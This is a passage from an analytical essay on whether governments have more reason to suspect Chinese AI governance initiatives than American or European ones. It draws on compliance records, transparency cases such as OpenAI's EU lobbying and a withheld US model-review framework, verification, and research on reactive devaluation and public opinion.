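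American AI policy mostly falls in areas where these checks are weakest. Pax Silica and the sale of the "American AI stack" are close to trade policy. Summit declarations resemble votes in the General Assembly, which Mattes describes as decisions for the executive alone. Congress hasn't approved an AI treaty that would be hard for a president to leave. A president doesn't need to defeat Congress to leave a voluntary declaration, because Congress had no part in it.

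The reversals since 2025 are therefore unsurprising. Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. The United States supported international work on AI safety at Bletchley, then refused to sign the Paris statement. It signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in 2024 but hasn't ratified it. It has also changed its chip rules repeatedly.

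At the start of 2026, the Trump administration also left the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights online, and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries build cyber skills. Basu reports that it had already cut the State Department's budget and staff for cyber diplomacy, which constrained the civil society groups the department paid to resist China's proposals on norms and standards. He adds that Chinese companies, academics and state-organised "nongovernmental" groups are filling the gap.

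The withdrawals are strong evidence against relying on American participation in voluntary bodies, but weaker evidence that the United States breaks its promises, because members are generally free to leave. Withdrawing openly at least gives partners a chance to adjust. A government that stays in and ignores the rules can do more damage to the group's purpose, although its partners still benefit from whatever it contributes.

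Some researchers think the democratic advantage is shrinking in the United States generally. IGCC's *Five Questions on Polarization and International Politics*, about a book by political scientist Rachel Myrick, traces the advantage to leaders' accountability to voters, opposition parties, legislatures and courts. According to Duke University (2025), where Myrick teaches, her book argues that polarisation is making American leaders less accountable in these ways, and so making the country a less reliable ally and a less credible adversary. In Democracy Works' *How America's political divides affect foreign policy* (2026), she describes widening policy swings from one administration to the next. Before the 2024 election, Mattes had similarly warned that if voters move to the extremes, leaders have less reason to stay near the centre, and a new president may undo a policy simply because the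 other party made it.

The continuity of US policy towards China is a partial exception. Biden kept Trump's trade war, and Trump in his second term has kept the core of Biden's chip controls but changed many details. Leeds and Mattes also found that the United States is unusually consistent in its use of sanctions. US hostility towards rivals is apparently more reliable than US help for partners.

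This volatility hurts the United States in its contest with China. Veronika Blablová, in the CEIAS collection, suggests that China might look like the more stable and predictable partner in AI because US rules on access to models have changed so quickly. But predictability is valuable only if the policy is good. For example, a government may be quite sure that Beijing will keep censoring criticism and still have good reason to worry about it.

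### China's own commitments

China has seriously breached past commitments. In the 1984 Sino-British Joint Declaration, a treaty on the return of Hong Kong, it promised the city a high degree of autonomy and freedoms including speech and assembly for fifty years from 1997. In 2020 it imposed a national security law on Hong Kong, and courts there have since jailed many opposition politicians. Britain has declared China in breach of the treaty, which China denies.

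A more relevant promise, about technology, came in September 2015, when Xi and President Barack Obama agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets for commercial gain. Security companies noticed fewer Chinese intrusions for a while. By late 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement, which China also denied. The deal had no inspectors, and by then the two countries were in a trade war, so it is hard to tell whether China would have kept the agreement under better conditions.

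China has done better at the World Trade Organization, where it has usually changed its rules after losing a case, although its trading partners often complain that the changes are too narrow. The United States blocked the appointment of judges to the organisation's appeals body until the body could no longer hear cases. A government worried mainly about commercial disputes might reasonably find China a better participant than the United States.

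These examples are too few to give a rate of compliance, but they suggest that China is least likely to keep its word where doing so would weaken the Party's political control. The same pattern includes its support for a UNESCO declaration against mass surveillance and for the human rights clause in the US-led UN resolution, since honoring either would weaken that control. By this reasoning, Beijing is quite likely to pay for the training courses it has promised through WAICO and to let members leave on a year's notice, but much less likely to keep a promise to respect freedom of expression.

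WAICO has no record yet. China was the first member to approve the founding agreement, but its legislature hardly ever rejects what the leadership proposes, so China's approval is a less informative signal than ratification by a legislature that could have refused. This is a real advantage of democratic institutions, but a government benefits only when it submits its commitments to them.

### If China kept every promise

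Another argument for suspecting China applies even if it keeps its promises. If a sponsor spreads censorship and surveillance, its reliability makes the problem worse. Suppose Beijing offers a city a network of facial-recognition cameras, trains the local police to use it and maintains it perfectly for twenty years. China would have been an exemplary partner, but the city's dissidents would be in more danger than if the equipment had never worked.

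China has already exported 5G networks and facial recognition systems to several continents through its Digital Silk Road. Basu thinks it will use WAICO to expand its network of AI cooperation centres, which includes one with Laos and one for the BRICS countries. Michael Caster notes in the CEIAS collection that China also presented a paper at the United Nations in the week of WAICO's launch, promoting each state's control over its own digital space.

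Blablová argues that norms may also spread less visibly, through infrastructure and models, without much help from official documents. A ministry that builds a public information service on a Chinese model could end up with Chinese limits on political topics even if no WAICO text mentioned censorship. If the model is open-weight, the ministry could try to remove those limits by retraining it, but that takes skills that many of WAICO's members joined to acquire.

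Governments can want to censor the internet and surveil the opposition without foreign encouragement, which complicates the charge against China. Democracies such as India and Indonesia block websites and shut down the internet, as do Russia and Iran. Basu attributes the spread of content controls primarily to domestic politics rather than simply to governments copying China.

But suppliers can make a difference. A city might buy 500 cameras at European prices but 5,000 at Chinese ones. Even if its mayor already wanted surveillance, the cheaper offer would make ten times as much of it possible. If another supplier would have sold the city 5,000 cameras on the same terms, though, the Chinese sale would change very little. Blaming China for surveillance abroad therefore requires evidence that the buyer would otherwise have had less of it, or a less harmful kind.

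Democracies also supply such tools. The Israeli company NSO Group sold Pegasus, software that secretly takes over a phone, to governments that used it against journalists and activists. Israel's defence ministry licensed the exports, and Israel was one of the first signatories of Pax Silica. French and Italian companies sold surveillance technology to repressive governments in Africa, including Muammar Gaddafi's in Libya. Elections in these countries didn't prevent the sales, which mostly harmed foreigners.

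They met more resistance afterwards, however. The United States put NSO on a trade blacklist in 2021, and in 2024 an American judge held the company liable for hacking WhatsApp users. It is hard to imagine a Chinese court doing the same to a surveillance company that Beijing favoured. Legal checks like these are a better reason to trust democracies than the theory of audience costs, because people can bring a case and judges can rule against an exporter. But the help came years late, and the American judge could act only because the dispute had reached an American court.

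The American withdrawal from the Freedom Online Coalition matters more here than to the argument about reliability, because the United States can't claim that its leadership protects free expression abroad while it leaves the groups set up to do so. Its decision is no reason to distrust the other democracies that remain in the coalition.

Concern about exported values also justifies more suspicion of some Chinese projects than others. According to CEIAS, Xi has promised developing countries an AI system that warns of dangerous weather. A country should check who controls the data and whether the forecasts are any good, but a storm warning leaves little room for ideology. Software for police stations or for moderating social media deserves much closer scrutiny, whether the company selling it is Chinese or American.

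### Who has most to fear?

Debates about whether "we" should trust China often assume that "we" are Americans or their close allies. A third country has to consider how likely each power is to use its leverage and also how much damage it could do. Suppose a Canadian official thought there was a 20% chance that China would use its technology to put pressure on Canada, and only a 5% chance that the United States would. If Chinese pressure would cost Canada 10 units and American pressure would cost 100, the expected losses would be

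China: 0.20 × 10 = 2

United States: 0.05 × 100 = 5.

On these invented figures, the official should work harder to reduce Canada's dependence on the United States, while trusting it more.

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, made a related point at Davos in January 2026. According to *From Davos to New Delhi, Rupture of Global Order Tests AI Governance* (Gillwald, 2026), he acknowledged that the US-led international order had never applied its rules equally and that the most powerful countries had gained from this. He said countries had accepted integration for mutual benefit, but it had become "the source of your subordination". Carney has been promoting "sovereign AI", which includes building computing capacity in Canada that American companies would otherwise supply. He also made a trade deal with China shortly before Gillwald wrote.

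His speech is useful evidence because Canada had benefited from the arrangement he criticised, and he tacitly admitted that it had gone along with the unfairness. He also had something to gain, since Canada was under pressure from US tariffs and he wanted other middle powers to join it in resisting. This motive doesn't make his description of the rules false. Many governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America had been saying much the same for decades, though they hadn't received the same acclaim.

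Gillwald, the founder of Research ICT Africa, doubts that the middle powers would do much better. She observes that they complained only after tariffs and a threat to Greenland, and did nothing when the United States excluded South Africa from the 2026 G20. During its own G20 presidency the year before, South Africa sought a strong ministerial declaration on AI and data but got a weaker statement by the chair, which Gillwald blames partly on Western democracies. She asks what the middle powers can offer the global South that BRICS can't. Her scepticism is fair, although BRICS has its own problem with a dominant member, China.

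The selective rules that Carney described pose a serious problem for the argument from regime type. The countries that bent the rules had courts, legislatures and voters throughout that period, but these didn't stop the practice, because democratic governments answer to people at home. A Kenyan company that loses access to American chips has no say in an American election. Democratic accountability may even encourage a president to take advantage of foreigners when doing so pleases American voters.

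Democratic leaders aren't accountable to Kenyans, but Chinese leaders aren't either, so this doesn't make China more trustworthy. A country's reasons for suspicion depend more on its own position than a focus on regime type suggests. Taiwan has strong reasons to fear China, which claims its territory and threatens to take it by force. Denmark had to worry about Greenland in 2026 because of threats from the United States, its most powerful ally. Laos depends heavily on Chinese loans and infrastructure, and would have good reason to be wary of Beijing even if China were a democracy.

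People within one country can also have different fears. An authoritarian government may worry that Washington will cut off its chips and see Chinese surveillance equipment as a useful service. Its opponents may have little to lose from an American export ban but a great deal to lose from the surveillance, so the government does not speak for them when it says it trusts China.

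## Does transparency justify suspecting China more?

Courts, legislatures and voters can punish a leader for breaking a commitment only if they find out about it. Critics of China could therefore base their case on openness instead of elections. Outsiders can learn a good deal about what the US and the EU are doing but much less about what China is doing, so they have fewer ways to check China's assurances. This would justify more suspicion of China even if all three were equally selfish, though how much more depends on what outsiders need to know.

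### Motives, decisions and compliance

A government can be open about why it wants an initiative, how it made a decision, or whether it follows the rules, without being open about the others. The State Department is frank about wanting American dominance, for example, but analysts couldn't tell how it chose Pax Silica's members. Another government might hide its reasons but let inspectors count its chips to check that it follows the rules.

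| What outsiders want to know | Where they can look | What often stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Motives | Speeches, strategies, internal papers | How much each aim mattered |
| Decisions | Drafts, lobbying registers, minutes, legislative hearings | Informal conversations and legal advice |
| Compliance | Inspections, court cases, journalism, whistleblowers | Breaches that nobody has reported |

Published texts are the easiest evidence to get, but officials choose what goes into them. Lobbying registers help show who is trying to influence a decision. The EU's register lists organisations' lobbying budgets and the laws they are interested in, but not what they asked officials for. Minutes and letters may reveal that, if the law lets people request them. Legislators can question officials in public, and courts can order them to hand over documents.

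Journalists and whistleblowers matter most when officials lie. In March 2013 the US director of national intelligence told a Senate hearing that the National Security Agency did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans. Three months later, Edward Snowden, a contractor for the agency, leaked documents showing that it was collecting their phone records in bulk.

### The OpenAI documents

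In the spring of 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, toured world capitals calling for global regulation of AI. On 16 May he told the US Congress that a government agency should license the most powerful systems. Five weeks later, Time magazine published documents showing that OpenAI had privately asked the EU to relax its planned AI Act. Time got the documents from the European Commission through freedom of information requests (Perrigo 2023, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*).

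The dispute was about who would bear the Act's heaviest duties. The Commission had proposed requiring transparency, traceability and human oversight for certain uses of AI that it classed as high-risk. Lawmakers were considering whether to class general-purpose systems, which customers can use for many things, as high-risk too. In June 2022 three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels and said this worried them, according to the Commission's record.

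That September, OpenAI sent a seven-page white paper to officials at the Commission and the Council, which represents the member states. The company made four main arguments:

- GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, wasn't high-risk in itself, though customers could use it in high-risk ways.
- Lawmakers should drop an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if people could mistake its text or images for human work. A duty to label AI-generated content would be enough.
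- Some uses in employment and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions for a person to check, should not count as high-risk.
- Companies should be able to update their systems quickly for safety reasons, without first going through a long official assessment.

OpenAI got much of what it wanted. On 14 June 2023 the European Parliament approved a version of the Act without the amendment OpenAI disliked, and with a shorter list of duties for "foundation models". Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now told Time that a new exemption for systems that only assist human decisions closely matched OpenAI's wishes. Parliament still had to negotiate the text with the member states, although Time called it final. The law adopted in 2024 kept a separate category for general-purpose models and put heavier duties on the most capable ones.

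The documents are good evidence of what OpenAI wanted but weaker evidence of what its lobbying achieved. Google and Microsoft had made similar arguments, and lawmakers may simply have found the arguments convincing, since a program that drafts exam questions for a teacher to check isn't very dangerous.

The documents don't prove that Altman was a hypocrite, either. He wanted licences for the most powerful systems, and the white paper was about weaker ones that OpenAI had built before ChatGPT, so a company could consistently hold both positions. Leufer's criticism is harder to answer. He said that OpenAI boasted about its safety measures but objected when anyone proposed to make them a legal minimum. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had commented at policymakers' request and supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

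Uncovering all this required minutes kept by the Commission, a public right under EU law to ask for them, and a magazine free to publish them. A Commission official also described the Brussels meeting anonymously. Even so, the story came out nine months after OpenAI sent its white paper and six days after Parliament voted.

### What outsiders can learn about Beijing

China softened one of its own AI rules at about the same time. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules on generative AI and invited comments for a month. The draft required companies to guarantee that their training data were true and accurate, which no developer of a large language model could realistically do. The final version, published in July, required them only to take effective measures to improve the data. It also exempted systems that companies don't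 offer to the public in China.

Anyone can compare the two texts, but people who suspect that Baidu or Alibaba lobbied for the changes have no reliable way to find out what the companies asked for. Chinese law lets people request government documents and sue if an agency refuses. But agencies can withhold records of their internal discussions, and the law doesn't cover the Communist Party, which makes the most important decisions.

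Beijing publishes plenty of material about its aims. On 17 June 2026, a month before the WAICO signing, officials held a press conference on a white paper about China's principles for global governance, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Such papers set out the government's official position, but they rarely reveal which ministries disagreed or about what.

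Leaks sometimes reveal more. In 2019 foreign news organisations published internal Party documents about the detention camps in Xinjiang, which Beijing had described as voluntary training centres. But a Chinese official who leaks documents risks a long prison sentence, and no newspaper in mainland China could safely print them. Some ordinary sources have also become harder to use. Since 2023, many foreign universities have lost access to parts of CNKI, the main database of Chinese academic papers.

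Cross-country research suggests that this difference is part of a wider pattern. In *Democracy and Transparency*, Hollyer, Rosendorff and Vreeland asked whether elections give governments a reason to release data. They found that democracies reported policy-relevant figures to the World Bank more often than non-democracies did. The difference remained after they allowed for national income, participation in International Monetary Fund programmes and lasting differences between countries.

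In later work, the same scholars built an index of data disclosure for 125 countries from 1980 to 2010 and used it to study autocracies. Those that disclosed more had more protests and strikes and were more likely to fall to mass unrest or become democracies, but less likely to suffer a coup. One explanation is that economic figures help unhappy citizens realise how many others are unhappy too. Cause and effect are hard to prove from such data, but the pattern gives autocrats a reason for secrecy unrelated to deceiving foreigners.

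These studies cover economic statistics, and a government could publish excellent inflation figures while hiding how it makes AI policy. They also describe averages, so they can't settle how open China is. China publishes many statistics, but in August 2023 it stopped releasing its youth unemployment rate after the figure reached a record 21.3%. It resumed about five months later with a new method that excluded students. In August 2025, President Trump fired the head of the US statistics agency after a weak jobs report, though the agency kept publishing the figures.

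### When the founding texts became public

The founding texts of WAICO and Pax Silica allow a more direct comparison. On 16 July 2026, the day the WAICO agreement was signed, China's Foreign Ministry published a summary that gave the agreement's aims but not its voting rules. Outsiders had the full text by 24 August, when Magliveras analysed it article by article.

Pax Silica's sponsor was about as open. The names of the original signatories were public in December 2025, and analysts were quoting the founding declaration in 2026. According to MLex, the State Department had published the June statement on AI and a full list of the countries that signed it by 26 June 2026. Japan's Foreign Ministry also posted the text. Journalists were analysing the San Francisco Declaration within three weeks of its signing on 15 November.

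The Americans may have been a little faster, but the WAICO agreement is more informative because it has rules on voting, money and withdrawal. So these texts give little reason to suspect China more. The texts on both sides also omit what other governments asked for in the negotiations and didn't get.

### Why scandals are a poor measure

Counting known scandals is misleading if some countries are better than others at exposing them, a problem called a selection effect. People who raise the symmetry objection often risk this error by listing Western scandals. The OpenAI documents would belong on such a list, and so might the Emirati investment in a currency linked to the Trump family.

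Suppose Western governments secretly bend AI governance initiatives to benefit themselves 10 times. If journalists, courts and campaigners detect 60% of these cases, the public will know of 6. Suppose the Chinese government does the same 20 times, but outsiders detect only 20% of the cases. The public will know of 4. Anyone who counted the known cases would think Western governments were worse, although China had done it twice as often.

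Dividing the known cases by the detection rate gives true totals of 6 / 0.6 = 10 for the Western governments and 4 / 0.2 = 20 for China. In practice, nobody knows the detection rates, and the totals depend heavily on them, so critics can make China look as bad as they like by guessing a low enough rate. If outsiders detected 40% of the Chinese acts, the 4 known cases would imply 10 in all, the same as for the Western governments. If they detected only 5%, the total would be 80.

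The opposite error to counting scandals is to assume the worst wherever information about China is missing. For example, many Western reports claimed that the Chinese government gave every citizen a single "social credit" score that determined what they could do. No such national score existed, though there were blacklists for people who ignored court judgments, a lot of business regulation and some local experiments with points. Some of this was objectionable.

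People often make a similar mistake with China's 2017 intelligence law, which requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. The law is good evidence that Beijing could demand data from a Chinese AI company, but it isn't evidence of how often Beijing does so or of whether any particular company has complied.

What should an observer think of a project that has produced no scandal at all? Suppose the observer starts with a 50% suspicion of self-dealing, uses the detection rates of 60% and 20%, and assumes that nobody reports a scandal where there isn't one. The chance that the project involves undetected self-dealing is then

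Western project: (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 29%

Chinese project: (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 44%.

Hearing of no wrongdoing is less reassuring about the Chinese project, because outsiders would probably have heard nothing even if something were wrong. The argument from transparency is sound to this extent, and it justifies somewhat more suspicion of China than of the West. But the observer's suspicion of the Chinese project still falls, from 50% to 44%. It is a mistake to become more suspicious after finding nothing, unless the secrecy itself is evidence of guilt.

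Secrecy is sometimes grounds for suspicion. A government that publishes most of its documents but withholds one probably has a particular reason, which may be embarrassing. But Chinese ministries routinely keep most internal papers secret, so their refusal to release a memo about WAICO would reveal very little about its contents.

### Washington's secret framework

The US government's unpublished framework for reviewing AI models before release is one such exception. Axios's *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported on 4 August that only participating companies would see the details.

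Protect Democracy, a non-profit group that campaigns against abuses of executive power, asked for the records on 7 August and sued on 1 September. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) sets out the group's complaint that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release their products, with no oversight from Congress or the public. Allen works for the plaintiff, so he has an interest in describing the secrecy as harmful, but nobody disputes that the framework was unpublished.

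The lawsuit had some effect at first, and by mid-September the government had handed over 132 pages. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that these pages had "very partly" revealed the framework. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework's text, the names of the "trusted partners" who could use models before release, the legal basis for the policy, and the terms on which companies joined a related clearinghouse.

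On 30 October the government refused to release anything more. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in November that the refusal came despite an agreement with the group in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes what the government withheld, 60 pages in all:

- the seven-page framework, dated 31 July
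- a seven-page draft of an executive order, which the government cited as the record of the policy's legal basis
- 46 pages of messages to AI companies about their trusted partners

The government said that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". This is plausible for some of the material, since describing how officials test a model's hacking abilities might help hackers. It is harder to see why the policy's legal basis should be secret. For that record, though, the government cited protections for legal advice and internal deliberation, not national security. The government also said that the partners' names came from companies' confidential customer lists. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these grounds.

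Aya Ibrahim, a senior fellow at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, pointed out that the government's evaluations of models for compliance aren't public either. In the institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, she says outsiders can't judge the quality of the tests or see which companies are shaping the framework.

In this case, China was more open than the United States. Its commerce ministry released its proposed AI export controls for public comment in October. A company in Jakarta could read the Chinese proposal and work out how it might be affected, but it couldn't do the same with the American framework. Washington does publish its chip rules, so this difference doesn't apply to all its policies.

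Still, the refusal was probably more informative than a Chinese one would have been. US law required the government to give reasons, and the government supplied an index of what it was withholding. From these the public learned the framework's length and date, and that officials were telling companies which customers could have early access. A judge may yet order the government to release more.

The United States isn't always so responsive. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the backlog of information requests reached a record in fiscal year 2025, and that even simple requests to the Education Department took 171 days on average. Protect Democracy got its answer in 12 weeks, but it had lawyers and went to court.

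The EU has also resisted disclosure. In May 2025 its General Court ruled that the Commission was wrong to refuse a request for text messages between its president, Ursula von der Leyen, and the head of Pfizer during Covid vaccine negotiations. The court could overrule the Commission, but the ruling came four years after the New York Times reported that the messages existed.

Openness also doesn't make a motive better. If the full framework showed that officials wanted to favour companies they liked, publishing it would help people object but wouldn't make the policy fair.

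### Checking compliance instead of trusting

Governments that distrust each other can still make agreements if they can check compliance without relying on anyone's word. The United States and the Soviet Union had little faith in each other's intentions, but their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let each side inspect the other's sites. They destroyed almost 2,700 missiles in under four years.

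AI agreements could use a similar approach. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes the full text of an example treaty that would delay superhuman AI until developers could build it safely. It also describes methods for locating and monitoring existing AI chips. Chips are easier to monitor than software because training a leading model takes many thousands of them, in buildings that use a great deal of electricity, while anyone can copy a program onto a drive.

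Suppose a country thinks there is a 40% chance that China would break such a treaty and a 20% chance that the United States would, and that a successful breach by either would cost it 100 units. Without verification, its expected losses are

China: 0.40 × 100 = 40

United States: 0.20 × 100 = 20.

If inspectors could catch 90% of breaches in time to prevent the harm, the losses would fall to 4 and 2. The country would still trust China less, but that would affect its decision much less. The risk of being caught might also deter some breaches and reduce the losses further.

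Even with verification, governments still have to judge each other's motives. Inspectors will miss some breaches, and a government that badly wants to cheat will work harder to hide them. It could also use inspections of its rivals' laboratories to steal their secrets. Or it might keep every rule until it was ready to leave the treaty, so its partners would still have to guess what it would want in five years. Verification can also lapse. Inspections under the missile treaty ended in 2001, and the United States later accused Russia of developing a banned missile and withdrew in 2019.

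Inspectors also need a precise rule to check. They could count the chips in a data centre, but they couldn't measure whether China was promoting a "non-discriminatory environment" for AI, one of WAICO's purposes, or whether the United States was exploring "opportunities to jointly export our AI stack". Magliveras notes that the WAICO agreement provides for only a Council and a Secretariat, although the Council can set up other bodies if it needs them. The Council could create an inspectorate, but WAICO's members would first have to make promises specific enough to inspect.

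## How people misjudge a rival's motives

When inspectors can't check whether a rival is keeping its word, governments and voters rely on their own judgement of what it wants. Psychologists have found that people judge adversaries' motives more harshly even when everything else is the same. This could contribute to asymmetric suspicion, which means demanding more evidence of good faith from one government than from another for a comparable proposal. Some of the extra suspicion of China could come from rivalry alone.

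### One disarmament plan under three names

In 1986 the psychologists Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger, with colleagues, asked American pedestrians about a plan for nuclear disarmament. Under the plan, the United States and the Soviet Union would halve their long-range weapons at once and get rid of the rest over about fifteen years. The researchers told some people that the plan came from President Ronald Reagan, others that it came from unnamed policy analysts, and others that it came from the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who had proposed a similar plan.

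Of the people who thought the plan was Reagan's, 90% judged it favourably, compared with 80% of those who thought it came from the analysts and 44% of those who thought it was Gorbachev's. Ross and Stillinger called this reactive devaluation, which means rating a proposal lower because an adversary made it. Support was 10 percentage points higher for Reagan's plan than for the analysts' and 36 points lower for Gorbachev's, so distrust of the adversary had a much larger effect than loyalty to the president.

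Some of that drop may be reasonable. A pedestrian can't easily work out who would gain from halving the arsenals, but Gorbachev presumably could, and he was unlikely to propose something bad for the Soviet Union. If one side's gain is the other's loss, his support is evidence against the plan. This reasoning is much weaker when both sides can gain, as they could from an agreement to report serious AI accidents.

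People also seem to devalue offers from much milder opponents. In another of the experiments, Stanford students compared two plans for selling the university's investments in apartheid South Africa. They tended to think less of whichever plan the university was about to adopt.

*Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) found the same effect in an ongoing conflict. Israeli Jews rated a real Israeli peace plan lower when they believed that Palestinians had written it. In a second study, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both rated a Palestinian plan lower when they thought it came from the other side.

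The second study also found that hawkish Israeli Jews, who favoured a hard line, thought a proposal from their own dovish government was relatively bad for Israelis and good for the Palestinians, while doves didn't. So people can also undervalue a proposal from a domestic opponent, and an American who dislikes President Trump might undervalue Pax Silica for much the same reason that a Chinese official does.

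A third study explored whether the name attached to a proposal changes how people interpret its terms. This could easily happen with AI agreements, which are full of vague phrases. People might see WAICO's aim of aligning governance rules as routine paperwork if it came from Geneva, but as a plan to export censorship because it comes from Shanghai.

### Love for us and hatred for them

The experiments on reactive devaluation measure what people think of a proposal. *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict* (Waytz, Young and Ginges, 2014) reports studies that asked directly about motives. Participants rated how far each side in a conflict acted out of love for its own group and how far out of hatred for the other. The table gives the average ratings from three of the five studies, where a higher number means a stronger motive.

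| Who answered | Whose motives | Love | Hate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 285 US Democrats and Republicans | Their own party's | 4.47 | 3.63 |
| | The other party's | 3.53 | 4.56 |
| 497 Israelis | Israelis' | 3.10 | 2.30 |
| | Palestinians' | 2.23 | 3.27 |
| 1,266 Palestinians | Palestinians' | 3.34 | 3.29 |
| | Israelis' | 2.77 | 3.45 |

Each American rated only one party, chosen at random, while the Israelis and Palestinians rated both sides. All three groups thought their rivals acted more from hate than from love. They saw love as the stronger motive for their own side, though among Palestinians the difference was tiny.

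Israelis and Palestinians can't both be right about which motive mainly drives Israelis, but the ratings don't show who is wrong. Waytz and colleagues use "bias" to mean a tendency to answer in a certain way, not an error.

In a fourth study, of 498 Israelis, those who saw Palestinian violence as driven by hate more than love were less willing to negotiate. The correlation was −0.23, so these beliefs accounted for only about 5% of the variation in willingness. The influence could also run the other way, since people who have given up on talks may look for a reason to justify their position.

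The last study tested a remedy on 331 Democrats and Republicans by offering some of them money to judge the other party accurately. Those not offered money rated the other party's hate at 5.27 and its love at 3.89. Those offered money rated hate at 4.35 and love at 4.70, reversing the usual pattern. People can evidently give a more generous account of their opponents when they have a reason to try. That doesn't make the account true, and some participants may have guessed that the researchers would check their answers against what the other party said about itself.

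The results are more relevant to export controls than to the founding of WAICO. Washington and Beijing each defend their own controls as protection and condemn the other's. Hatred is different from self-interest, and hardly anyone thinks China founded WAICO because it hates other countries.

### What the word "democracy" does

Political scientists have also tested whether people trust a country more when they learn it is a democracy. In *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (2013), Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks described an unnamed country that was developing nuclear weapons and asked whether respondents would support attacking its nuclear sites. They randomly described the country as a democracy or a non-democracy, and also varied other facts, such as whether it was an ally.

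Among 762 British adults, about 34% supported attacking a non-democracy and 21% a democracy. Among 1,273 Americans, the figures were about 53% and 42%. Respondents saw democracies as less threatening and had stronger moral objections to attacking them.

Johns and Davies, in *Democratic Peace or Clash of Civilizations*, found that the British and American publics were somewhat more willing to use force against dictatorships than against democracies. They also varied the target country's main religion and found that people were more willing to attack a Muslim country than a Christian one.

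Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy argue in *Separate but Unequal* that the word "democracy" leads people to picture a mostly white country, and that this explains much of their reluctance to attack democracies. If they are right, some of people's apparent confidence in elections is confidence in people who seem familiar, which is not a defensible reason for suspecting China more.

Respondents in these experiments may have had a good reason for their answers. Democracies have rarely fought each other, so it may be sensible for people in one democracy to see a nuclear-armed democracy as less dangerous. Respondents also knew very little else about the country. The word "democracy" might matter less to an official who could read the full text of an agreement and check the sponsor's record.

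### Attitudes to AI agreements

Recent research on AI comes close to testing reactive devaluation. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Each person chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international, but none had a named sponsor.

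Across the seven countries, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it put safety ahead of innovation, and about 3 points more likely if it was international. But Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference. Mutual suspicion could explain why the two leading AI powers were the exceptions, but their people may also expect their own country to do well alone, whatever they think of its rival.

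Americans worry about China's AI but do not reject international control of the technology. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a spring 2025 RAND survey of 2,000 US adults. When asked how concerned they would be if China led the world in AI, 72% answered 6 or higher out of 10.

The survey also asked respondents whom they would trust most to manage increasingly capable systems. The most common answer was "none of the above", but multinational and public-private partnerships were the most popular of the named options. People who were more concerned about China were more likely to choose the US government or private firms, but their concern made no significant difference to support for a multinational partnership. The question didn't specify whether China would be a partner, and many respondents may have pictured a group of allies.

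Most Americans also support a treaty on AI weapons. In a survey by CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, 74% wanted the United States to work towards banning lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce the ban, down from 81% in 2024. Respondents first read arguments for and against, which makes this better evidence than a quick poll. But they were asked about an effort by their own government, so we can't tell from their answers whether they would support the same treaty if Xi proposed it.

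Researchers could settle this by telling different participants that the same AI agreement came from Washington, Beijing or an unnamed group of experts, as Ross and Stillinger did with a disarmament proposal. None of these three studies tests an AI agreement this way.

### Whom people trust to regulate AI

Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) gives medians for 25 countries, meaning that half the countries were above each figure and half below:

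| Regulator | Trust it to regulate AI effectively | Don't trust it |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 53% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 48% |
| China | 27% | 60% |

The gap in public trust between the EU and the United States is wider than the gap between the United States and China. People who treat "the West" as a single sponsor, whether trustworthy or not, therefore disagree with much of the public. Europeans' trust in the EU only partly explains its lead, since a median of 54% trusted it in the EU countries surveyed and 48% did elsewhere.

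People tend to trust their own governments to regulate AI. *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a median of 55%, with the most trust in India and the least in Greece. The Greek result shows that people don't automatically favour their own side.

These figures are imperfect evidence about motives, because the question was about regulating AI *effectively*. Someone might doubt China's intentions but think its regulators are very effective, or think that Washington means well but can't pass a law. People can also think a country is competent without trusting it. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* describes a poll by the consultancy Public First of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. In 11 of the countries, a clear majority thought China was ahead of the United States in AI, but this didn't mean they trusted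 China more.

General opinion of the two powers has changed quickly. Pew Research Center (2026) interviewed 42,151 people in 36 countries between February and May 2026. In 2025 most people still viewed the United States more favourably than China, but that was no longer true in 2026. Pew's report, *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S*, traces the change across 20 countries that Pew has surveyed every year since 2023.

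Neither country changed its type of government in those years, so a fixed preference for democracies can't explain the shift. Many people were probably reacting to what the Trump administration did. This is mildly encouraging because it suggests that people's suspicions depend on events as well as old loyalties, though it doesn't show that they judged the events correctly. China wasn't among the 36 countries, so the survey didn't measure how Chinese people see the West.

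### What the bias proves

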